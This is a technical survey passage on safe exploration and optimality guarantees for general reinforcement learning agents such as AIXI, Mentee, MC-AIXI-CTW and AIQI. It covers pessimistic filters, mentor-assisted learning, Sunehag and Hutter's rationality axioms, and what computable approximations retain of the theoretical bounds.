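Sunehag and Hutter suggest adding a pessimistic filter that rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one of the agent's candidate environments. The agent then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions, and the error bounds apply to the environments with the forbidden actions removed.

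In the trapped lever example, the filter rules out pulling right, and the agent collects 0.6 per step. If environment A is the true one, the agent loses 0.3 per step forever, but the error bound doesn't include this loss because the better action is no longer available. In the heaven and hell example, the filter rules out both actions, so the agent has to consider both again and is no better off than without the filter. If the candidates include all computable environments, every action is disastrous in at least one of them, so the filter rules out everything.

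A more thorough form of pessimism applies to the whole decision. The agent follows

arg max_π min_{ν ∈ G(h)} V(π, ν, h),

the policy with the best worst case over its hypotheses. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists this among existing approaches to safe exploration, with confidence intervals for the environment's probabilities as the set of hypotheses. In heaven and hell, the best worst case is 1/2, which the agent gets by tossing a coin.

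This pessimistic agent also avoids experiments that do little harm. If the right lever gives a reward of either 0.9 or 0.1 and the agent can return to the left lever at any time, trying the right lever is worth 0.55 in the worst case and staying left is worth 0.6, so the agent never tries it. A filter that only excludes disasters would allow the attempt. Caution alone therefore keeps the agent from learning about untried actions, unless it can learn about them in some other way.

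### Letting a mentor explore

A mentor can supply this information by choosing some of the actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets the mentor act. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy by watching.

Mentee's rule is almost the same as Inq's, but it uses the mentor's behaviour instead of Inq's own expeditions. As with Inq, a prior with finite entropy limits how much Mentee can learn, so the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict what would follow from the mentor's policy, and it can choose any policy that looks better.

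Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, even if the mentor isn't an expert. The proof assumes that the effective horizon is bounded, the environment is computable and the mentor's policy belongs to Mentee's class of hypotheses.

Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with traps. An agent that enters one receives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps.

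The guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and Mentee may still destroy itself by acting on a wrong generalization. The theorem also compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over after Mentee's own history. If Mentee is already in hell, the mentor could earn nothing there either, so Mentee still counts as matching the mentor.

### Bounds that count irreversible mistakes

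*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures the risk of catastrophe directly. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The agent may ask a mentor what to do, but the share of steps at which it asks must tend to zero as T grows.

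The paper first shows that this is impossible in general, even if similar situations carry similar risks. Suppose situations are random points between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent can't infer which action is safe in one section from what it learns in others. If it asks for help only 1,000 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is then about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly survive.

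An agent can survive if its mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For such a class, Plaut, Zhu and Russell construct an agent whose total extra risk tends to zero as the length T of its run grows. They left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions.

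In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They define regret as the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1, so this measure includes the lasting effects of earlier mistakes.

Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action from training data it gets by asking for help at random steps. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the current state is within a distance ε of an unfamiliar state in which it has already asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If not, it asks for help again and copies the mentor. At the start of heaven and hell, every state is unfamiliar, so the agent copies the mentor.

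The main assumption, local generalization, limits the harm from acting on a prediction. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a state at distance x, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L·x, for some constant L. When an n-dimensional space contains all the states, regret and the expected number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors for L, the complexity of the mentor's class and the spread of the states.

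For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent sets ε to 0.001 and acts on about 32 wrong predictions, again ignoring constants. Each adds at most 0.001·L to the probability of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have, so together they add at most about 0.032·L. Ending up there can reduce the total reward by at most a million, so the regret is at most about 32,000·L.

In higher dimensions the agent has to ask many more questions, because covering the space takes far more states. The table shows the share of steps at which it asks for help, calculated from the formula above.

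| Dimension n | Share after 10⁶ steps | Share after 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

Abrupt dangers also weaken the bound. Suppose a step forward is safe one centimetre from a cliff edge and fatal at the edge. With distances in metres, L must be at least 100. For n = 1, the formula then guarantees nothing until T exceeds about 10⁸, because it allows a regret of more than T. The agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, observe the state fully and know the class of possible mentor policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

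The agent's performance is limited by what it can learn from its mentor's policy, so if the mentor enters a trap, the agent does too. In an earlier result by Kosoy (2019), described by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can approach optimal reward even if the mentor is not optimal, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes chooses the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, so the agent can eventually ask the mentor about every state.

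These bounds apply to MDPs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter wrote in 2020 that, for environments that depend on the whole history, no existing agent had a stronger guarantee than Mentee's, except for agents that, by their theorem, will be destroyed or incapacitated.

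## Rationality axioms as a second design criterion

An agent can meet an error bound and still explore when nothing it could learn would change its best action. Suppose it knows that one option gives noisy rewards that average between 0 and 0.3, and another gives rewards that average between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty takes the first option for 100 steps, because it knows least about that one, and then takes the second forever. It makes at most 100 ε-errors, well within a bound of 300, but it loses at least 0.4 in expected reward on each of those steps.

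Sunehag and Hutter use these two intervals to argue that designers need a second criterion. An error bound shows that an agent learns well from its experience, but the agent can sometimes meet the bound with strategies no designer would want, such as destroying itself to avoid later errors. Lattimore and colleagues concede that in some classes the algorithm with the fewest errors would enter a trap, and they blame the criterion for this. Sunehag and Hutter therefore use axioms of rational choice to exclude bad decision functions before they look for guarantees.

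### Strict rationality and a single distribution

The axioms concern bets. The agent is about to observe one of m outcomes, and a bet x = (x₁, …, x_m) gives it the reward x_i, which may be negative, if outcome i occurs. The bet −x is the other side of x, with every gain and loss reversed. An agent is strictly rational if:

1. It finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both.
2. It finds x acceptable exactly when it finds −x rejectable.
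3. If it finds x and y acceptable, it also finds ax + by acceptable for all positive numbers a and b.
4. It accepts, and would not reject, any bet that gives a positive reward whatever happens.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves from a slightly different version of these axioms that exactly one probability distribution p₁, …, p_m explains the agent's decisions. The agent accepts x if the expected reward Σ p_i x_i is positive, rejects it if the sum is negative, and may do either if the sum is zero.

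For example, suppose a bet pays 3 if it rains and costs 1 if it stays dry. An agent that gives rain a probability of p expects to gain 4p − 1, so it accepts if p is above 1/4. An observer could work out p by varying the odds until the agent's decision changes.

The proof represents each bet on two outcomes as a point in a plane. The third axiom implies that the acceptable bets form a wedge with its tip at the origin, and the second implies that the rejectable bets form the wedge's reflection through the origin. The interiors of the two wedges can't overlap. If they did, some bet x and its other side −x would both lie inside the acceptable wedge. The wedge would then also contain a small disc around the origin, which is halfway between x and −x. Every bet is a multiple of one in this disc, so every bet would be acceptable, including guaranteed losses, which the axioms forbid.

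The Hahn–Banach theorem implies that a straight line, or a hyperplane when there are more than two outcomes, separates two convex regions whose interiors don't overlap. Here the line passes through the origin, and because every bet is acceptable or rejectable, the acceptable bets fill one side of it. The direction perpendicular to the line gives the numbers p_i. The fourth axiom ensures that none is negative, and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities.

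Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities, and Savage derived both. Sunehag and Hutter take the rewards as given and derive only the probabilities, which is close to Ramsey's and de Finetti's idea of inferring probabilities from betting odds. They also derive Bayes' rule. After the first of two horse races, an agent can treat a bet on the second as a bet on both races that pays nothing unless the first ended as it did.

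This also covers sequences of decisions. Over a fixed number of steps, a policy leads to one of finitely many histories, each with a total reward, so a policy is also a kind of bet. A strictly rational agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under a single belief ξ, as AIXI does.

The first axiom is demanding because it requires an opinion on every possible bet. Sunehag and Hutter note that a decision maker with only one task may not need probabilities. For example, someone choosing between two pizza companies that match in quality and price only has to judge which is more likely to deliver on time.

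### Weak rationality and a set of distributions

In a 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter, in *Optimistic AIXI*, replaced the symmetry between accepting and rejecting with optimism. In the 2015 version, an agent is weakly rational, or a rational optimist, if:

1. It either accepts or rejects every bet, and never both.
2. If it rejects x, it does not reject −x.
3. If it rejects x and y, it also rejects ax + by for all positive a and b.
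4. It rejects any bet that loses whatever happens.

The agent can no longer reject both sides of a bet, but it may accept both. The third axiom now applies to rejected bets, so the agent may also accept two bets separately and reject their sum.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent has a set P of probability distributions, and that it accepts a bet if the expected reward is positive under at least one distribution in P and rejects it if the expected reward is negative under all of them. In the plane, the rejected bets again form a wedge, but it may be narrower than a half-plane. A narrower wedge is the overlap of several half-planes, and each half-plane's edge corresponds to one distribution in P.

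They add that P never needs more distributions than there are outcomes. This is true for two outcomes but not for three. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and if P is a disc inside it, no finite set of distributions leads to the same decisions as P.

To choose between options, the agent considers swapping one for another. It regards x as at least as good as y if it would accept the bet x − y. The optimistic choice is the option j that attains

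max_j max_{p ∈ P} Σ p_i x_i^j,

where x_i^j is the reward from option j if outcome i occurs. Under the distribution that attains this maximum, no other option has a higher expected reward, so the agent would accept a swap to option j from any of the others. When the options are policies and the distributions come from candidate environments, this is the optimistic decision function.

Both sets of axioms rule out choosing the option that gives 0 to 0.3 over the one that gives 0.7 to 0.8. That swap loses at least 0.4 under every distribution, so the agent must reject it.

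Sunehag and Hutter add a third option that gives between 0.2 and 0.85. A strictly rational agent with uniform beliefs over the intervals takes the option that gives 0.7 to 0.8, because it expects 0.75 from that option and 0.525 from the third. The optimist takes the third option because its maximum is 0.85 rather than 0.8. The weak axioms allow the optimist's choice because it could gain up to 0.15 over the other option, but they also allow the opposite choice, which could gain up to 0.6.

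The weak axioms therefore permit optimism but don't require it. The case for choosing it over the other permitted options comes from the convergence theorems and error bounds. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) credits Sunehag and Hutter with a full characterization of rational agency that justifies optimism for exploration, which is a stronger reading than the axioms alone support.

### The pessimistic counterpart

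Economists have used sets of distributions to model caution. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory, a decision maker ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Sunehag and Hutter note that swapping the roles of accepting and rejecting in their weak axioms gives a similar pessimist, who accepts a bet only if its expected reward is nonnegative under every distribution in the set.

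The table compares three agents that consider bets on rain. The optimist and the pessimist both think the probability of rain is between 20% and 50%, and the strictly rational agent thinks it is 30%.

| Bet | Expected reward at 20% | Expected reward at 50% | Optimist | Strictly rational agent | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 if it rains, lose 1 if dry | −0.2 | 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
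| Lose 3 if it rains, win 1 if dry | 0.2 | −1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Win 1 if it rains, lose 2 if dry | −1.4 | −0.5 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The pessimist also takes the option that gives 0.7 to 0.8 and never tries the one that gives 0.2 to 0.85. Sunehag and Hutter consider caution natural for an agent that only predicts. They defend optimism for an agent that has to find out how to succeed, because it must take some risks to gain experience. They assume that the agent takes one bet at a time, learns only from bets it accepts, and can't plan over its whole life.

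### One bet at a time

An agent that accepts both sides of a bet may be open to a sure loss. Suppose a bookmaker charges 0.1 for each of the first two bets in the table. The optimist still accepts both, because the first has an expected reward of 0.9 if the chance of rain is 50%, and the second has an expected reward of 0.1 if the chance is 20%. The bets cancel out, so the optimist loses 0.2 in charges whether or not it rains.

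Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent doesn't accept several bets at once, so its willingness to take either side doesn't necessarily expose it to this loss. If the bookmaker offered both bets together, the agent would reject them under the fourth axiom.

The reply is incomplete if the bookmaker can offer the second bet before the first is settled, because the weak axioms would then let the agent accept both in turn. They would even let it swap the option that gives between 0.7 and 0.8 for the one that gives between 0.2 and 0.85, and then swap that for the one that gives between 0 and 0.3, although it would never swap the first directly for the third. The optimistic rule prevents both mistakes because it compares totals. Holding only the first bet could be worth 0.9, while holding both is worth −0.2. Among the three options, the rule never ranks the one with a maximum of 0.3 above the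 one with a maximum of 0.8.

Sunehag and Hutter don't discuss a harder case, in which the agent becomes optimistic about a different environment at each decision. Suppose a light turns red or blue with equal probability before each choice. A safe option always gives a reward of 0.6, and a risky one gives 1 or 0. In environment A, the risky option gives 1 with probability 0.9 after red and 0.1 after blue. In environment B, these probabilities are reversed.

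After red, the optimist takes the risk because it yields 0.9 in environment A, and after blue because it yields 0.9 in environment B. Its average reward is 0.5 in either environment, while the safe option always gives 0.6. An agent that makes this choice only once has no reason to accept the lower reward.

If the choice recurs, the optimist benefits from what it learns. Each result multiplies the odds of one environment over the other by nine. With the exclusion threshold z = 0.01, the agent drops the false environment after about four choices on average. It then takes the risk only after the favourable colour and earns 0.75 per choice. Optimism is therefore easier to defend when the agent will make similar choices many times.

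### Learning only from accepted bets

An agent learns a lever's reward only by pulling it, so an agent that refuses a bet on an untried lever also gives up information about it. Sunehag and Hutter argue that what an agent learns from early bets can raise its later earnings, so some bets are worth taking even if the agent expects to lose on them.

But the axioms don't concern learning. In the formal setting, the agent observes the outcome whether or not it accepts the bet, as with the weather. If the true probability of rain is 20%, an optimist that accepts the first bet in the table every day loses an average of 0.2 per day until it has learned enough to stop. An agent that only watches the weather learns just as quickly and loses nothing. The premise about information is therefore an extra condition for preferring the weak axioms to the strict ones, and it holds for levers but not for bets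 on the weather.

### Planning over less than a lifetime

Sunehag and Hutter recommend the strict axioms for an agent that can optimize a plan for its whole life, and the weak ones for an agent that has to decide step by step because it can't plan that far ahead.

Suppose one option always gives 0.75, and another gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.85. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the second option's mean of 0.525 with 0.75 and never tries it. Trying it once yields 0.225 less than the safe option on average. But there is a 15% chance that it is better, by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain is about 0.0077 on every later step. A Bayesian agent that plans over its whole life therefore tries it if γ is above about 0.97, even without optimism.

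By the standard of its own prior, a Bayesian agent that plans fully already explores the right amount, which supports the objection that optimism only compensates for poor planning. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* notes that people normally assume Bayesian agents explore in a principled way, which is why Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring was surprising.

The Bayesian agent still lacks the guarantee. With γ = 0.9, it never tries the uncertain option, so it stays up to 0.1 below the optimum forever if that option is better. Leike and Hutter suggest fixing this by adding an exploration component or optimism. A full-horizon Bayesian therefore doesn't need optimism to be rational, but it needs some further reason to explore to do well in every environment of the class. Thompson sampling can also provide one, and Leike and colleagues used it to obtain optimality in mean.

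Sunehag and Hutter's guarantees measure value with the same discount factor that the agent uses to plan, so they don't show that a short-sighted optimist does well over the longer period its designer cares about. Optimism makes up for a short planning horizon only when the possible reward is close enough for the agent to consider it. Suppose one lever always gives 0.6 and another might give nothing for three pulls and 1 from then on. An optimist with γ = 0 never tries the second lever, because it gives no immediate reward in any candidate environment.

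### Is pure exploration irrational?

Sunehag and Hutter call MERL and BayesExp irrational because both have phases in which they explore to eliminate hypotheses. They say MERL might test an option worth between 0 and 0.3 even when another is certain to give 0.9.

That example doesn't fit MERL, the algorithm that Lattimore and colleagues published. MERL searches for the largest disagreement only among policies that are optimal in at least one remaining environment. An option worth at most 0.3 isn't optimal in any of them, so MERL never tests it.

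MERL does differ from an optimist in other cases. Suppose three environments remain:

| Environment | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 |

The predictions differ by 0.3 for the left lever and by 0.65 for the right one. The right lever is the best choice in B, so MERL tests it. The optimist pulls the left lever because it might give 0.9. But the weak axioms also permit MERL's choice, since switching from left to right would gain 0.05 in B. More generally, they permit any policy that is optimal in some remaining environment, because no other policy does better in that environment. Sunehag and Hutter can exclude MERL only by requiring the optimistic rule itself, which is stronger than their axioms.

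Their criticism applies better to the version of BayesExp that maximizes information gain, because that version considers every policy. If rewards come in steps of 0.1 and the agent's beliefs are uniform, the option worth 0 to 0.3 has four possible rewards and the option worth 0.7 to 0.8 has two. The expected information gain is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 from trying the first and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from trying the second. While its threshold is between these numbers, the agent would deliberately choose the worse option. However, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes a version for finite classes that explores only policies that are optimal in a remaining environment or in the Bayesian mixture.

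This version also has a better error bound than MERL. Both papers leave values unscaled, so for γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale is ε = 0.5 in their formulas. At that tolerance, with 11 environments and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 800 million ε-errors for BayesExp and nearly 10¹⁴ for MERL. The BayesExp bound matches Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound up to one logarithmic factor. Lattimore and Hutter also show that the algorithm makes fewer errors when the true environment is easier than the worst case. They added the exploration phases because a purely Bayesian agent may explore too little to have any finite bound.

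The optimistic agents have a comparable result for stochastic environments only when γ = 0. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that replacing BayesExp's exploration with optimism would also give a nearly optimal bound. Since Lattimore and colleagues designed MERL with a proof in mind, the proof for the optimistic agent may be missing more because the analysis is hard than because the agent is weak. Until someone finds that proof, a designer who wants a finite error bound for arbitrary stochastic environments and γ above 0 has to choose one of the agents that Sunehag and Hutter call irrational.

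An optimist also can't seek information for its own sake, even when this is clearly worthwhile, an objection Sunehag and Hutter don't consider. Suppose one of 100 levers always gives 1, the others give nothing, and a sign shows which lever gives 1. Reading the sign takes one step and gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, reading it first is worth 0.9 in every environment. But for each lever, pulling it immediately is worth 1 in some environment. The optimist therefore keeps pulling levers, fails about 50 times on average, and never reads the sign.

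Only the optimistic rule forbids reading the sign. A Bayesian agent with uniform beliefs reads it at once, because trying even one lever first would lower its expected value to about 0.81. BayesExp with information gain reads it within one effective horizon. The weak axioms also permit reading it, because for every plan that starts with a lever, there is an environment in which reading the sign first is better.

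*Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes an alternative to information gain and optimism. Its measure of how much the agent still has to learn takes rewards into account. It is the average amount, under the agent's beliefs, by which the values of optimal policies might differ from what the agent expects. The paper proves that an agent becomes asymptotically optimal if and only if this quantity tends to zero. Testing the option worth at most 0.3 doesn't reduce it, because no optimal policy uses that option. Reading the sign reduces it to zero in one step.

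## What computable agents keep of the guarantees

No computer can run the agents with the strongest guarantees. A computable agent has to use a smaller class of environments, plan fewer steps ahead and consider only some of the possible policies, and each of these restrictions violates an assumption of the proofs.

| What the agent cuts | Premise that fails | What the proofs use it for |
|---|---|---|
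| Environment class | The class contains the true environment, or the agent's belief dominates it | To show that predictions merge with the truth, or that the agent keeps the truth among its hypotheses |
| Planning horizon | The agent's policy is optimal for its hypothesis over the whole effective horizon | To show that accurate predictions lead to nearly optimal actions |
| Search over policies | The agent finds the policy with the highest value | To show that an optimist's best pair promises at least the optimal value in the true environment |

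The last two cuts can cause large losses even if the agent's hypotheses are correct. With γ = 0.99, a six-step plan covers only 6% of the discount weight. A complete search takes a lot of computation even in simple cases. With two actions and a horizon of 29 steps, which is enough for γ = 0.9, the search must compare about 540 million action sequences for a single deterministic environment. Sunehag and Hutter list practical implementation as an open question.

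### How uncomputable the ideal agents are

A function is computable if a program can output its value and stop. It is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) describes AIXI as only asymptotically computable, but Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that it is not even limit computable.

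One obstacle to computing AIXI is that it has to compare the values of its actions exactly. If two actions have the same value, a program's ranking of them may keep changing forever. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can ignore such small differences, and Leike and Hutter proved that a version of AIXI with this tolerance is limit computable. They also constructed a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Neither agent is usable in practice, because it would have to act with no way to tell whether its computed choice will still change.

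Hutter's AIXItl is computable. At each step, it runs every program shorter than l bits for a limited time t and follows the one with the highest provable value. With l = 100, it runs about 10³⁰ programs before every move.

### Context trees as a cheap mixture

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. It replaces the universal class with context trees and the complete search with random simulations.

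The agent encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits. Each of its hypotheses is a tree that predicts the next bit from the last few bits. A tree can use more bits in some situations than in others. For example, it may use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if the last bit is 0, which gives it three contexts. If a context has been followed by 1 *a* times and by 0 *b* times, the agent estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*a* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1), the same formula as the stochastic law described earlier.

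The prior gives smaller trees more weight. Each node shallower than the maximum depth halves the weight, so the example's five-node tree has a prior weight of 1/32 if the maximum depth is 3.

The number of trees grows extremely fast. There are 677 trees of depth at most 4, 458,330 of depth at most 5 and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth at most 10. Context tree weighting (CTW) computes the exact Bayesian mixture over all of them without listing them. Let KT(n) be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that followed context n. At each node above the maximum depth, the algorithm computes

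P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the contexts with one more bit of memory. The first term covers the trees that stop at n and the second covers those that split there. At the maximum depth, P(n) is simply KT(n). A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so for depth 10 the agent updates 11 nodes instead of 10¹⁸¹ hypotheses.

Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the agent sees the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. After the initial 0, a tree without memory gives the remaining four bits a probability of 3/128. A tree that uses the last bit gives them 9/64, which is six times as high. Both trees start with a weight of 1/2, so the tree with memory now has a weight of 6/7.

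### Planning a few moves ahead

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures by drawing observations and rewards from its mixture. It builds a search tree of the actions and observations it has simulated. At each point in this tree, it favours actions that have high average simulated reward or that it has rarely tried. Beyond the tree, it chooses simulated actions at random.

The probability that this method finds the best plan for its horizon tends to 1 as the number of simulations grows without limit. But the agent ran only 500 simulations per move while learning. In Pac-Man, each move has 4 possible actions and 2¹⁶ possible observations, so four moves allow about 5 × 10²¹ futures, without counting differences in reward.

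Veness and colleagues report that their agent adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, between 2 and 12 depending on the task. In Pac-Man it plans only four moves ahead. Sunehag and Hutter instead describe it as searching to the end of an episode. They also give 0.99999 as an example of a discount factor, but in Veness and colleagues' settings that number is the rate at which random exploration declines.

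With such a short horizon, a Bayesian agent tries something new only if it expects a benefit within a few steps, so Veness and colleagues add random moves. In Pac-Man, the probability of a random move at step t is 0.9999 × 0.99999^t, which is about 37% at step 100,000 and 0.005% at step 1,000,000. Over an infinite life, the expected number of random moves is only about 100,000, so with probability 1 the random exploration eventually stops. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, by contrast, starts infinitely many bursts of exploration.

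### What MC-AIXI-CTW achieved

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. For each small problem, the table gives the planning horizon, the number of past steps the agent's memory can hold, and how much experience the agent needed to play nearly optimally. The last two columns compare the agent's average reward per step with that of a simpler planner, which uses the same learned model but simulates only random actions after the first move.

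| Problem | Planning steps | Remembered steps | Experience in steps | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 8 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 7 | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 2 | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
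| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made the greatest difference in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to complete several steps in the right order. It has to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors while sitting down, then stand up and open the other door. Opening the wrong door brings a penalty of 100. In most of the other problems, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning. The agent matched or outperformed two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all the small problems where the experimenters could run them.

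In Pac-Man, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and any food or ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Each step took 26 bits to encode and its memory held 96 bits, so it could remember fewer than four steps. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

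### The guarantees left to MC-AIXI-CTW

Some guarantees still hold in environments that follow a fixed rule and depend only on the last n steps. If the trees are deep enough, the agent's value estimate for any fixed policy it follows becomes accurate. Veness and colleagues prove that the average expected squared error over b steps falls roughly as (log b)/b.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" proves a stronger result for countable classes of such environments where the agent can always recover from mistakes. The average reward of a Bayesian agent that plans to the end of its life approaches the optimum as that life gets longer. The paper uses this result to support the claim that MC-AIXI-CTW also performs optimally in the long run, but acknowledges that the argument isn't completely rigorous. One reason is that the estimator in each context represents uncountably many possible probabilities,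 while the theorem requires a countable class.

The planning horizon is a larger gap. The theorem concerns an agent that plans over all its remaining steps, but the agent in the experiments planned at most 12 steps ahead.

### Guarantees and rewards in grid worlds

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared several agents under similar limits. The agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid and could see only which neighbouring tiles were walls. They received a reward of −1 for walking onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. It looked like an empty tile, so an agent could find it only by visiting it. The best policy was to go there and stay, which gave an average reward of 75 per step.

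Each agent planned six steps ahead and ran 600 simulations per move. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon for a tolerance of 0.05 is about 300 steps. Thompson sampling should follow each sampled environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, but Aslanides and colleagues had to use the six-step planning horizon instead.

Over 50 runs, the Bayesian agent earned more reward than Thompson sampling, but only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments. Each time Thompson sampling drew an environment, it headed for one tile and waited there for up to six steps, although a single visit would have revealed the dispenser 75% of the time. It also couldn't plan a route to a tile more than six steps away. The gap narrowed when each agent had 100 milliseconds per move and a horizon of ten steps, because Thompson sampling simulates only one environment instead of the whole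 mixture.

The agents with stronger guarantees therefore earned less reward. But the guarantee matters when a Bayesian agent would stop exploring too early, and that was unlikely in this experiment. The agents had a list of 100 environments, one for each possible location of the dispenser, which included the true one. An agent lost about 1 unit of reward per step while searching and gained 75 per step once it found the dispenser, so a Bayesian agent would have kept searching until it found the dispenser if it planned far enough ahead.

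The choice of hypotheses also had a large effect. The Bayesian agent did much better with a model that left the contents of every tile uncertain, including walls, than with the list of 100 environments. It had more to learn, so it explored more. On a 20 × 20 grid with several dispensers, though, it settled for one of the worse ones and never found the best. In another test, where the dispenser always gave a reward, an agent that followed the first uncontradicted hypothesis on its list beat the Bayesian agent. The list began with tiles near the starting point, so the agent searched those thoroughly before going further.

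Aslanides and colleagues' paper contains no results for BayesExp, which Cohen and colleagues later included in their own grid experiments, described earlier.

### AIQI: predicting returns instead of observations

Kim and Lee's AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) predicts its own returns, so it needs no planner. The designer chooses a horizon H, a number of levels M for rounding returns, a period N and an exploration rate τ. For each action, the agent predicts the probability of each possible return over the next H steps, with returns rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest average predicted return. Otherwise, it picks an action at random.

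The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture over functions that map histories and actions to probabilities of returns. The agent needs the actual returns to update the mixture, but it knows the return from a step only after H steps. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one records a return only at every Nth step. With H = 3 and N = 5, for example, one predictor covers steps 5, 10, 15 and so on. The return from step 10 is complete after step 12, in time for the prediction at step 15.

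### Why AIQI becomes nearly optimal

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that with probability 1 the value gap is at most ε in the limit. They require

- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10,
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)),
- H to be the effective horizon for a tolerance of at most ε(1 − γ)/10, and
- N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log γ.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the agent needs 2,000 levels of return, 117 predictors and a horizon of 73 steps. It may make at most one random choice every 2,000 steps on average.

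The proof begins with merging. If the mixture contains the true distribution of the agent's returns, its predictions converge to the truth. The agent then nearly always takes the action that is best, given how it will behave afterwards. This alone doesn't make it optimal, because a good first action may look bad if the agent would follow it up badly. Kim and Lee therefore relate the value gap to the one-step loss, which is how much the agent could gain by changing only its next action:

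gap now ≤ γ · (expected gap one step later) + one-step loss.

The expectation assumes a particular action, the one for which the optimal value exceeds the agent's value most. Applying the inequality L times gives

gap now ≤ γ^L + (largest expected one-step loss)/(1 − γ).

With the settings above, rounding, the limited horizon and random moves together contribute at most 0.003 per step, or 0.03 in total. The proof can use L = N − H + 1 = 45, which adds 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.009. This leaves about 0.01 for prediction errors.

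The inequality requires accurate predictions even for sequences of actions that the agent would normally avoid. Random moves give every sequence some probability, but with two actions, the chance of choosing a particular sequence of 45 actions through random moves alone is only about 10^(−162). The proof therefore applies only when the total variation distance between the predicted and true futures is below about 2 × 10^(−163). The agent may perform well long before that, but the theorem does not give a time by which it must.

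AIQI also never stops making random moves, which is dangerous in an environment with traps. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other ends reward forever. With the settings above, the agent picks the fatal action at random once in 4,000 steps on average, so it is certain to pick it eventually. Before then, the risk lowers the agent's value by only about 0.0025, well within the tolerance of 0.05.

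### A class that contains the agent's own returns

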